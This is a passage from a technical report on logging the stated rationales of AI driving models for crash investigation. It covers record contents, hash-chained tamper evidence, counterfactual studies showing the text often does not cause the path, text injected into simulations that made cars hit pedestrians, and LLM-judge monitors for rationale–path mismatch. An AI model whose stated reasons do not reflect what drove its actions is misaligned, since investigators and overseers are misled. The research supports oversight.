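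Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators got in touch. The two programs that sent Ford data on BlueCruise and driver monitoring did not report airbag deployment. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency-call system sent Ford some crash data, including the state of the airbags, but not whether BlueCruise was on. A company that stores rationales on a server and deletes them after a few days could easily lose the relevant ones before it knows it needs them.

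### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB had asked for better records long before these crashes, in two linked recommendations it made in 2017 after a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida. In H-17-37, it asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need to understand an automated control system's part in a crash, including the system's control status and the frequency and duration of its actions. In H-17-39, it asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles and to make the data readily available to investigators at both NHTSA and the NTSB.

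Neither recommendation led to a rule. In 2020 the NTSB classified both as "Open—Unacceptable Response", meaning that the recipient was not acting on them adequately. NHTSA's 2024 agenda included a first step towards adding data on partial automation to Part 563, but the agency dropped it in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed both recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and replaced them with H-26-3, which it immediately classified as "Open—Unacceptable Response".

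Under recommendation H-26-3, NHTSA would amend Part 563 so that new passenger vehicles with Level 2 capability record, at a minimum, whether the system was available, whether it engaged or refused to, what alerts it gave the driver and what faults occurred. A companion recommendation, H-26-2, is for a system that automatically notifies the manufacturer of reportable crashes.

The minimum list in H-26-3 is narrower than what Ford's BlueCruise module recorded by choice, because it omits detected objects, confidence levels and camera images. It also omits reasons, so if NHTSA adopted the list word for word, a manufacturer could comply without recording any. The NTSB did write "at a minimum", which leaves NHTSA free to ask for more.

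### DSSAD and the UN rules

An EDR cannot show whether a person or the software was driving. For automated driving systems, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) is meant to record this. NHTSA describes its output as time-stamped "flags" that distinguish human from machine operation, whereas an EDR stores a continuous series of values for reconstructing a crash.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The device logs the date and time of events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a collision that the system detects. For some events it also stores a cause. For example, a takeover request may carry a code showing that the system had failed or that the driver was unavailable.

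These codes come closest to a legal duty to record a system's reasons. The regulation fixes the list of causes in advance, so the code for a system failure means the same thing in every car, whereas a rationale can name any cause in any wording. The codes also cover only changes in who is driving, not why the system slowed or changed course while it was in control.

DSSAD requirements concern automated driving systems, so they leave out Level 2 systems such as BlueCruise and the Mercedes system in California. The European Union's newer EDR rules fill part of that gap. According to the NTSB, they require EDRs in new passenger cars to record the state and rate of activation of all safety and accident-avoidance systems. These records could show that emergency braking activated, but not what the software braked for.

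The UN rules for automated driving systems adopted in June 2026 consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types and a Global Technical Regulation that other countries, including the United States, can use as a basis for their own rules. Both rest mainly on a safety case and on monitoring after vehicles enter service. *ADS* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations, summarises the global version without listing any data that a vehicle must record. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) shows that negotiators were still changing the UN Regulation's data-recording specifications shortly before the vote. It does not list the items affected, so it leaves open whether a manufacturer must keep text that the system generates.

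The United States has no DSSAD requirement. An engineering group within the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asked NHTSA to adopt its DSSAD standard, IEEE 1616.1, as part of the 2026 EDR rule. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond its proposal, and said it would keep treating EDR and DSSAD as separate systems. If the United States votes for a global regulation with DSSAD requirements, NHTSA must start a rulemaking to consider them, but it need not adopt them.

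No American rule or NTSB recommendation calls for keeping a system's reasons, so developers in the United States decide for themselves whether to keep them, for how long and in what form.

### What a rationale record would have to contain

Together, the failures in the Ford cases and the way VLA models work suggest what a developer would need to store for each planning step.

The log should hold the exact words the model generated, not a tidied version from the passenger's screen. Some models generate a rationale only when needed, so the log should also mark every step at which the model wrote nothing and record why. Separate codes could stand for "skipped", "interrupted" and "reused from an earlier step". Without those codes, an empty field would be as easy to misread as Ford's default value of "Moving".

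Each recorded step needs at least three time stamps: when the cameras took the newest image, when the model finished the text, and when the car began to follow the trajectory. If the model takes half a second to finish, a car at 72 mph has moved 16 metres since the image, and a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb. All recorders in the car should use one clock. In the Ford investigations, the NTSB had to line up the times in the data sent to Ford with those in the driver-monitoring module. In Philadelphia, the police report put the crash four minutes later than the car's data did.

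The log has to show which trajectory the model produced with each rationale. Otherwise an investigator can't check consistency, meaning whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre that the rationale states. The log also has to show what the vehicle then did, because a separate safety system may have overridden the trajectory, as Einride intends for its trucks, or a Level 2 driver may have braked first.

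The record should identify the model version in use at the time of the crash, because developers update their software over the air and the model in the car may change before the investigation. The car needs to store only a short identifier, but the company has to archive the model itself. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10.5 billion parameters, which take up about 21 gigabytes at two bytes each. The identifier should also cover the settings and any fixed instructions the developer adds to the model's input, because changing those can change the output.

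A usable record would need to include the model's inputs, which are the camera images, the car's recent motion and any text instruction. Investigators need these to check whether the rationale matched the scene and to do a replay, which means running the same model version again on the logged inputs.

Alpamayo 1.5 draws its trajectories at random from a range of likely paths, so the same images can produce different paths on different runs. Engineers can repeat a draw if the log records the sampling settings and the random seed, which is the number that starts the draw. A different chip may still round numbers differently and produce a slightly different result, so the log also needs the original output.

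**Proof against alteration.** A company could be tempted to remove an embarrassing sentence, and an opposing party may allege that it did. One safeguard is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The software can link the steps in a chain:

h_i = H(r_i, h_i−1)

Here r_i is the full record of step i, H is the hash function, and h_i−1 is the code from the previous step. Changing or deleting a record changes its code and every later one. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so the car should send the final code to an outside party as soon as a crash occurs. The automatic notification that the NTSB wants under H-26-2 could include it. This would show only that nobody had changed the record since the car sent the code.

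The IEEE group warned NHTSA that third parties could also delete data through a car's diagnostic port. It proposed encrypted keys that would prevent tampering while letting the owner and others with a legal right read the data.

It is not clear who would own a driving model's stated reasons. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in an event data recorder (EDR) belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others may read them only under listed exceptions. But the federal definition of an EDR centres on a car's "dynamic time-series data", such as speed over time. A sentence about a pedestrian, stored in a separate module or on a company server, fits that definition poorly. Unless lawmakers settle who owns such text, the owner of a crashed car may have a right to its braking data but not to the model's stated reason for braking.

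### How much room it takes

The text of the stated reasons takes little storage. A 100-byte rationale, about the length of a short sentence, generated ten times a second for 20 seconds comes to 100 × 10 × 20 = 20,000 bytes, or 20 kB. The rest of the record takes more space, and the images take far more. The table uses Alpamayo 1.5's default of four cameras and 64 trajectory points, and assumes ten planning steps a second over the 20 seconds that Part 563 will require. The byte counts for the smaller items are rough estimates.

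| Item | Size per step | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 100 bytes | 20 kB |
| Trajectory (64 points, three numbers each, four bytes per number) | 768 bytes | 154 kB |
| Times, car's motion, instruction, seed, settings and status codes | 200 bytes | 40 kB |
| Hash | 32 bytes | 6 kB |
| Four camera images, 320 by 576 pixels, uncompressed | 2.2 MB | 442 MB |
| Four camera images, 1,280 by 963 pixels, uncompressed | 14.8 MB | 3.0 GB |

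Everything except the images comes to about 220 kB. The images, at the size the model receives them, take about 2,000 times as much space as that, and about 22,000 times as much as the rationales alone. The last row uses the larger size of the driver-facing photograph in the San Antonio car. An investigator might want pictures at least that sharp, because a cyclist visible to the camera may have disappeared when the software shrank the image for the model.

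The crash images from the Philadelphia car fall far short of either size. The BlueCruise module kept three images from one camera for the last two seconds, including the moment of impact. A model with four cameras, each taking ten images a second, would have received about 80 images in that time, each with nearly ten times as many pixels, so nobody could have replayed such a model from Ford's images.

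Ordinary video compression could cut the 442 MB to perhaps a fiftieth, about 9 MB, but it discards detail. The slightly changed images might lead the model to write a different sentence during replay, and engineers could mistake this for a fault in the model. A developer could avoid this by compressing the images before the model receives them, so that the stored version is exactly what the model used. The model would then work with less detail on every drive so that a few crashes would be easier to investigate.

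The images also need different hardware. Uncompressed, they arrive at about 22 MB a second, and no airbag module could copy 442 MB to permanent memory on backup power after an impact. The car would have to write them continuously to a separate drive and protect the most recent ones from being overwritten after a triggering event. The triggers need to be broader than an EDR's, because a collision with a pedestrian may not activate an EDR. Ford's driver-monitoring module also saves data when the driver brakes suddenly or emergency braking engages, and a rationale recorder could use the same triggers.

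The text takes up much less space than the images, which gives developers a reason to keep the text and discard the images. From the text alone, a company could show what its model wrote at 21:14, but nobody could check whether a pedestrian was there or run the model again. If regulators one day require rationales, a rule covering only the text would take little storage to meet but would preserve the part of the record that is hardest to verify. Keeping the matching images for just the last five seconds would take about 110 MB per crash at the model's own image size.

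## Whether the stated reason caused the manoeuvre

In the crosswalk example, the robotaxi company wants to use the line "Slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" to explain why its car braked. The line could be a good explanation in two ways. The model may have planned the car's path from the line, so that the line itself led the car to brake. Or the pedestrian may have caused the model to brake through some other process, in which case the line was accurate but had no effect on the braking.

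When a driving model's stated reason for a manoeuvre is a pedestrian, an investigator mostly cares whether the pedestrian caused it. Researchers have mostly tested whether the sentence giving the reason affects the car's path, because they can edit the sentence and run the model again. Their results still matter to the investigator, since a sentence that affects the path can also cause a crash when it is wrong.

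### What faithfulness requires

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that chose the action. Reasoning can have either property without the other. For example, generating a sentence gives the network extra computing steps before it plans, and those steps might improve the path whatever the sentence says.

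Their causal condition for faithfulness describes an experiment. Researchers replace one step of the model's text and leave the scene as it was. If the text is faithful, the action must follow the replacement. When they change "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, although the images still show a road on which it should keep its lane. In symbols, the condition is

p(a | do(z_k = z'_k), o, z_<k) = E[p(a | z_K)]

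Here o is what the model observes, a is the trajectory, and z_1 to z_K are the steps of the text. The term do(z_k = z'_k) means that the researchers force step k to have the new content z'_k instead of letting the model write it. E is the average over the later steps that the model would then write for itself. For a rationale with only one step, the condition shrinks to

p(a | do(z = z'), o) = p(a | z')

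The observation o does not appear on the right-hand side, so the images can affect the trajectory only through the text. A driving model could hardly meet this condition in full. "Slow down for the red light" doesn't give the curve of the road or the distance to the light, and a planner with only that sentence could not stay in its lane. Alpamayo's action expert uses the images as well as the text. The condition is therefore an ideal, and experiments measure how close a model comes to it by changing the text and observing how the path changes.

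Foutter and colleagues also prove that a faithful model's text will always fit the scene, the path and its own earlier steps. But a model can write text that fits while computing its path without using that text, so a consistency check can show that a stated reason is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful.

They then asked whether better reasons go with better driving. On 200 samples, they compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards good outputs. An annotator looked at the image and both texts, and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The team also recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

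The later version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the annotator preferred its text, but it also improved where the annotator preferred the earlier version's text and where both texts misdescribed the scene. Accuracy along the direction of travel improved about equally when the two texts were similar, whether or not they matched the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and path inconclusive. Nobody edited the text in this evaluation, so it can't show whether the text caused the path, but the results do show that an investigator shouldn't treat a sensible manoeuvre as confirmation of the reason logged with it.

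### Editing the sentence

A year earlier, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) gave the most sceptical account of driving models' reasoning in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. Their "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis" is that driving models learn to plan from shortcuts in the text they receive alongside the images, and that their stated reasoning is a plausible by-product with no effect on the plan. Planning stayed strong when they trained models without the reasoning or the images, but got worse without the accompanying text. They also gave false accompanying text to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which described the scene correctly but still planned a path that matched the false text.

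Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, object that the training comparisons only test whether learning to reason improves a model's planning. They do not show whether a finished model uses its own sentence in a given scene. The team, from the South Korean university KAIST, tested that directly on four models. They fed each model an edited version of its own text, kept the images and the random seed the same, and recorded the new trajectory. They made five kinds of edit:

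- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- **Swap** inserts the decision sentence from another scene.
- **Mistake** uses a language model to rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" becomes "nudge right".
- **Negate** uses a fixed template to reverse the decision, so that a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian becomes one about a clear path.

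A model may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. To correct for this, the team also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the effect:

effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

The path change is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. To judge whether a change was large for a given model, the team also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the camera images. The table gives the results in metres. The team used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, both collections of recorded drives.

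| Model (test data) | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

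AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether text was present than on what it meant. Removing AutoVLA's text moved its path by about half a metre, while substituting a sentence from a different scene moved it by a centimetre on DriveLM. Telling ORION to do the opposite of what it had planned had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to meaning. All three edits that changed the decision moved its path, by 14 to 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. The Mistake edit moved the end of the path, 6.4 seconds ahead, by 2.1 metres on average. The earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, responded clearly only to the Mistake edit.

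Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text had almost the same effect on its path as paraphrasing it would have had. This is probably because a correct sentence mostly repeats what the model already has from the images, whereas a false sentence conflicts with them. It is therefore hard to say whether the sentence caused the braking, since the car would probably have braked without it, but a different sentence could probably have changed the braking.

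These are averages over hundreds of scenes, so a small average may hide a few scenes in which the text mattered a lot. They also measure how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction the new text called for.

The influence of a model's text in a single scene can be quite different from its average influence. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced models' reasoning in one scene with rationales that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and hid different parts of the models' input in turn. Changing the rationale did not change Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory, whichever inputs they hid, even though KAIST's average for the same model is well above zero. OpenREAD, another driving model, also kept the same trajectory whenever it had the camera images. Chembu and colleagues call this an "existence proof". It shows that a model can ignore its text, but not how often.

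### Removing the object that the sentence names

The KAIST team's other experiment comes closer to an investigator's question. They edited every camera frame to remove the object that the model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared these edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

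The new rationales never cited the missing object, which is good evidence that these models' sentences depend on what the cameras show. But the planned paths did not always change with the rationales. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its planned path stayed roughly the same. The truck therefore can't have been necessary for that path.

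The robotaxi company could do the same with its crosswalk video. If the model still brakes after engineers remove the pedestrian, she was probably not the reason, whatever the log contains. If it no longer brakes, she probably was. Object removal can thus support the claim that the car slowed because of the pedestrian, but it doesn't show whether the stated reason affected the planner.

The team also checked whether unedited rationales matched unedited paths. On DriveLM, when AutoVLA's rationale described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The path matched the rationale in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both about the rate expected by chance.

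The measure may underrate the Alpamayo models. It compares the end of the path with the car's starting direction, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right counts as a move to the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart at the median, so many of them were probably turns at junctions, which are easy to score. When people judged whether Alpamayo 1.5's path carried out its stated manoeuvre, Yu and colleagues counted mismatches in 26 of the 100 cases where the rationale was reliable.

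Even if AutoVLA's high score is right, agreement between its stated direction and its path is weak evidence that the statement caused the path. The two nearly always matched, yet giving the model a sentence from another scene barely changed the path. The model probably derived the turn from the images and the route instruction, and used the result for both the statement and the path.

The object named in a stated reason can also be one that merely stands out. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affect the car. On average, the ten driving models they tested did better on questions about objects that mattered than on questions about conspicuous objects that didn't, such as a van parked on the far side of the road. The three general-purpose models showed the opposite pattern.

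Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37 percent of the questions correctly, while random guessing would score about 46 percent. Some of its answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. It had the fourth-smallest trajectory error of the 13 models, and across all of them there was almost no correlation between answering well and planning well. An investigator who questions a driving model after a crash may therefore be testing an ability that had little to do with how it drove.

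### Wrong text in a moving car

The KAIST results cover single plans. In a moving car, each plan changes the position and speed from which the next one starts. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs (2026) tested three models in the CARLA driving simulator. In some runs, the car kept driving while the model received false text at every step. As a control, they put each model's own text back through the editing procedure, and the paths changed only by tiny rounding differences.

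On an empty road with a green light, Alpamayo 1.5 was given the sentence "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane." In a single plan, the sentence shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.39 metres. When the model received the sentence at every step and the car followed the resulting plans, the car was about 2 metres behind its normal position after two seconds and 20 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. A sentence about a pedestrian had a somewhat smaller effect.

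The text could also make the car less safe. The researchers put a real obstacle into the simulation and repeatedly told the model that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. Without the false text, the car had stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four runs, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the false text had no effect on the braking. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the images when the hazard is hard to see, but not when it fills much of the view. Four runs per condition are too few to estimate collision rates, but the pattern merits further testing.

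Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes generated the false text itself. On an empty suburban road, it wrote about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist and got stuck in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. An investigator would be right to treat the false text as part of the cause of such a stop.

Telling ORION that a pedestrian was blocking the lane raised its average speed from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. One piece of ORION's own text made it brake, and the text had almost the same effect after the researchers shuffled its words into nonsense. Replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, roughly doubled the effect. ORION's text did influence its path, but through patterns in the words that had nothing to do with their meaning.

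ORION nonetheless scored best on agreement. The researchers sorted its stated intentions and its planned speeds into accelerating, holding speed and slowing down, and the two matched 74 to 100 percent of the time in every scenario. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13 percent as it approached a stopped car. It tended to brake early, and its text still called for braking after its own car had nearly stopped. In a crash log, this mismatch could look as if the stated reason had no effect on the plan, when the two differed only in timing.

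The simulator probably exaggerates Alpamayo's dependence on text. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real driving, so they may interpret CARLA's artificial images less well and rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their Alpamayo effects as an upper bound, although they expect the direction of the effects to be the same on real roads. ORION's developers trained it on CARLA data, so its results don't have this problem.

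### When the text and the path change together

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who both work at NVIDIA, altered the camera images rather than the text. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, both clean and with noise, darkness, glare or fog added in eight ways. When even one word of the rationale changed, the path deviated by 21.8 metres on average, 5.3 times the 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same.

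Under the paper's formula, each of these distances is the square root of the summed squared gaps at all 64 points of the path, so it is larger than the typical gap on the road. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives a typical gap of about 2.7 metres per point when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't.

A model's stated reason and its path can change together without one causing the other. Suppose fog hides the car in front. The rationale changes from "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" to one about an open lane, and the path becomes faster. The new sentence might have produced the faster path, or the fog might have changed the model's internal state, which then produced both. Either way, the path would change most in the scenes where the text changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link as "correlational rather than causal". Putting the old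 sentence back while leaving the fog in place would separate the two explanations, because if the car still sped up, the new sentence was not the cause.

Random numbers might also account for part of the difference. The researchers reset the seed before every run, but the model uses random numbers to choose its words before it draws its path. A rationale of a different length may change which random numbers are used for the path, so the path could change even if the planner ignored the words.

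Other results in the study show that the text and the path did not always change together. Darkening the images changed 39 percent of the rationales but raised the average error of the paths by only five centimetres. Under the heaviest noise, paths deviated by 8.6 metres on the paper's measure, or about a metre per point, even where the text had not changed.

The researchers also stopped the model from writing its rationale by allowing it only a single token (a word or part of one). Its average error rose from 2.06 metres to 2.33 metres. This makes the reasoning functional in the terms of Foutter and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, because any text might have helped and the single-token limit may have had other effects.

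A changed rationale can still be useful evidence even if it did not cause the manoeuvre. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used it to flag paths that had deviated by more than five metres on their measure. It flagged 65 percent of those paths and 10 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 6. Under the heaviest noise, the ratio fell to about 2. This drop could not be detected from the wording, because the model's statements that the lane was clear were equally confident whether the images were clean or badly degraded.

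### Why the results conflict

Researchers at KAIST and Uber both used Alpamayo 1.5. The KAIST team calls the coupling between reasoning and action weak, while the Uber team calls the model's text "strongly causal". They disagree partly because they used different measures.

Uber's team divided the average shift in the path by its spread, a measure called Cohen's d, and found that the false warnings had a large effect, with values around 1. KAIST's team compared the shift with the one that occurs when the model loses its cameras, a far more drastic change than any edited sentence, so even the largest edit produced only a fifth of the shift caused by losing the cameras. In metres, the two teams' results for a single plan are of the same order of magnitude. A shortening of 0.39 metres over two seconds is only about 2 percent of the 17 metres a car would cover at the simulation's top speed. An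 investigator cannot tell from either comparison whether the car would have stopped before it reached the pedestrian.

Much of the rest comes from continuous driving, where a small shift in every plan adds up to many metres. But the Uber team injected the same sentence at every step, whereas a real model may write something false once and correct it a tenth of a second later. An investigator reading a log should therefore check how long a false reason lasted. One wrong line among twenty correct ones is unlikely to have moved the car far, but the same line repeated for three seconds might have.

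The results also depend on the scene and the edit. Uber's researchers injected warnings about obstacles on empty roads, where the images contained nothing to brake for and nothing that clearly required the car to keep going. KAIST's researchers edited text about real, often busy scenes, whose images may have supported the original decision. That fits Uber's finding that text has more influence when the visual evidence is faint. Deleting a sentence also tests something different from reversing it, as Alpamayo 1.5's results show.

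Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 have the same architecture but were trained differently. Nguyen and colleagues found that the text's effect on single plans was three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5, and they attribute the difference to reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between text and action. In both their results and KAIST's, Alpamayo 1.5's path depends more on what its text means. The single scene in *CausalDriveBench* is too weak to overturn that finding.

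### What an investigator may assume about an untested model

The developer's design documents can sometimes rule out the stated reason as a cause. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their tests because its planning component doesn't receive the reasoning text. In a car built that way, the logged text can't have affected the manoeuvre, although it may still describe the scene correctly. If the planner does receive the text, the investigator knows only that the text could have affected the manoeuvre. ORION's planner, for example, works from the accumulated text, but the meaning of that text made no sensible difference to its path.

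A high rate of agreement between stated reasons and manoeuvres should not change this assessment, because ORION and AutoVLA both agreed well with their own text but responded poorly to its meaning. Results from an earlier version of the model don't carry over to the current one. The same caution applies to distilled models, since the tests above used published research models, not the smaller ones that companies intend to put into production cars.

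Without testing the version that was driving, a company can't present the sentence as the cause of a sensible manoeuvre or dismiss a false sentence as harmless commentary. If a car hits a pedestrian at the kerb and its log reads "keep speed since the road is clear", the text may have helped to cause the crash, as it did in the Uber simulations. An investigator should treat that possibility as open until someone has edited the sentence and rerun the model on the logged images.

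Until then, once the video has confirmed that the pedestrian was there, investigators should give the logged line a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of why the car slowed.

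## Checking a stated reason against the sensor record and by replay

Investigators can move that ratio away from 1 if the log contains more than the stated reason. They can compare the reason with the video and other sensor data to test its grounding, and with the logged trajectory to test its consistency. These comparisons can expose a false or mismatched reason. Testing what the path depended on requires a replay with the stated reason or the scene altered, which investigators can run only if they also have the model and the inputs it received.

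### Comparing the sentence with the scene

DriveAlignBench gives an idea of how often a rationale fails such comparisons. It contains 150 pairs of rationale and trajectory, which Yu and colleagues collected by running Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator with 3D scenes rebuilt from recordings of real drives. The annotators looked at the rationale and the video, but not at the trajectory, and called a rationale reliable if it met three criteria:

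- **Grounding:** every fact it gives as a reason is accurate, and the model's images support it.
- **Safety:** the manoeuvre it proposes would not endanger anyone, leave the road or break a safety-related traffic law.
- **Coherence:** the facts plausibly justify the manoeuvre.

Of the 150 rationales, 100 met all three criteria. Of the 50 that failed, 43 had a grounding error, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent; some failed in more than one way. In one grounding error, the model wrote that it would keep its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" when that vehicle was in the next lane.

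Reliability depended heavily on the kind of decision:

| Stated decision | Reliable rationales | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 | 81% |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 | 77% |
| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Yield | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The model did well when the reason was directly visible, and badly when it had to work out which lane led where or whether a gap was free. An investigator should therefore be more sceptical of "change lanes left since the gap is clear" than of "keep distance to the car ahead". Yielding is probably the closest category to the crosswalk line, but eight examples are too few to conclude much. The overall failure rate of one in three does not carry over to ordinary driving, because Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety.

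The annotators also rejected claims that the images did not support, even ones that might have been true. For example, they rejected a reference to a slower vehicle ahead when the images didn't make its relative speed clear. An investigator with radar data might find that the vehicle was slower. It's worth recording separately whether the sentence was true and whether the model could have known it from its images, because a lucky guess is weak evidence of what the system had registered.

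Stated reasons also often leave things out. In the CARLA simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons included a red traffic light only 24 percent of the time from more than 20 metres away, but 89 percent of the time within 10 metres. When they included a light, the colour was correct more than 80 percent of the time at every distance. A log that omits a red light 30 metres ahead is therefore poor evidence that the model missed the light, though the rates may differ on real images.

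### Comparing the sentence with the planned path

A rationale usually describes a manoeuvre relative to lanes and other vehicles, while a trajectory is a list of positions. In one DriveAlignBench pair, the model wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and the car did move left relative to the lane, from 0.96 metres right of its centre to 0.54 metres left. But the road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading.

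Yu and colleagues built three automatic monitors to detect mismatches. A rule-based monitor uses about 200 phrases to translate each rationale into standard manoeuvres, then looks for the same manoeuvres in the path. An "ego-frame" monitor gives the rationale and the path's coordinates to an AI model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counting as a mismatch.

The lane-aware monitor also gives the judge information about the road. It takes the possible routes from a detailed map and picks the one closest to the path, measured by the sum of the squared sideways distances between them. It then gives the judge the car's distance from the lane centre at each point.

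The researchers tested the monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable rationales. People had found mismatches in 26 of them. The usual score for such a test is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of mismatches that the monitor finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rule-based monitor scored 0.38. The other two depended on the judge:

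| Judge | F1, ego-frame | F1, lane-aware | Mismatches found, lane-aware (of 26) | False alarms, lane-aware (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 23 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 23 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 21 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 21 | 4 |

Lane information helped every judge, mainly by reducing false alarms on curves. A small model with that information did better than the strongest judge without it. The judges still sometimes read a rationale too literally. One rejected a "stop" because the car was creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. The monitors also had no data on other vehicles, so they had to guess from the car's own speed whether it had kept its distance. An investigator could add the distances to other vehicles from the sensor record.

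Most of the judges were too slow to check every plan in a moving car, but speed matters little after a crash. A 20-second log with ten plans a second contains 200 pairs. At a median of 3.75 seconds per pair, the DeepSeek judge would need about 12 minutes. People could then review the pairs it flagged.

### How much a mismatch weighs

The annotators also judged whether each planned path would create a hazard if the car followed it. For the 100 pairs with reliable rationales, the results were:

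| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path does not match the rationale | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Path matches the rationale | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The likelihood ratio of a mismatch, as evidence that the path was unsafe, is

LR = P(mismatch | unsafe) / P(mismatch | safe) = (7/9) / (19/91) ≈ 3.7

Before anyone compares the text with the path, the probability of an unsafe path is 9 percent (odds of 9 to 91). A mismatch raises it to 27 percent. A match has a likelihood ratio of (2/9) / (72/91), or about 0.28, and lowers it to 3 percent. The likelihood ratio of 3.7 for a mismatch is rough because the sample has only nine unsafe paths. A standard approximation puts its 95 percent interval at about 2 to 6.

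The ratio also depends on which model makes the comparison. The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones, for a ratio of 3.9. With Jev 1.14 it also flagged 7 unsafe paths, but it flagged 38 safe ones, and the ratio fell to 1.9.

These figures come from selected scenes in a simulator, after people had removed the unreliable rationales. One rejected rationale was to nudge left to overtake, although a car was coming the other way. A path that didn't follow it would count as a mismatch but would be safer. An investigator who hasn't screened the rationales therefore can't assume that a mismatch is a sign of danger.

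An unreliable rationale was only a weak sign of an unsafe path. Yu and colleagues counted 17 unsafe paths among the 150 pairs. Of the 50 unreliable rationales, 8 came with the 17 unsafe paths and 42 with the 133 safe ones, so an unreliable rationale was about 1.5 times as common with an unsafe path as with a safe one.

The unsafe paths were also plans rather than crashes. The model replans every tenth of a second, so it may replace a bad plan before the car has followed much of it. Yu and colleagues tried counting a mismatch only if the monitor had flagged two plans in a row. With the Qwen judge, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58 to 88 percent, but the share of mismatches found fell from 88 to 60 percent.

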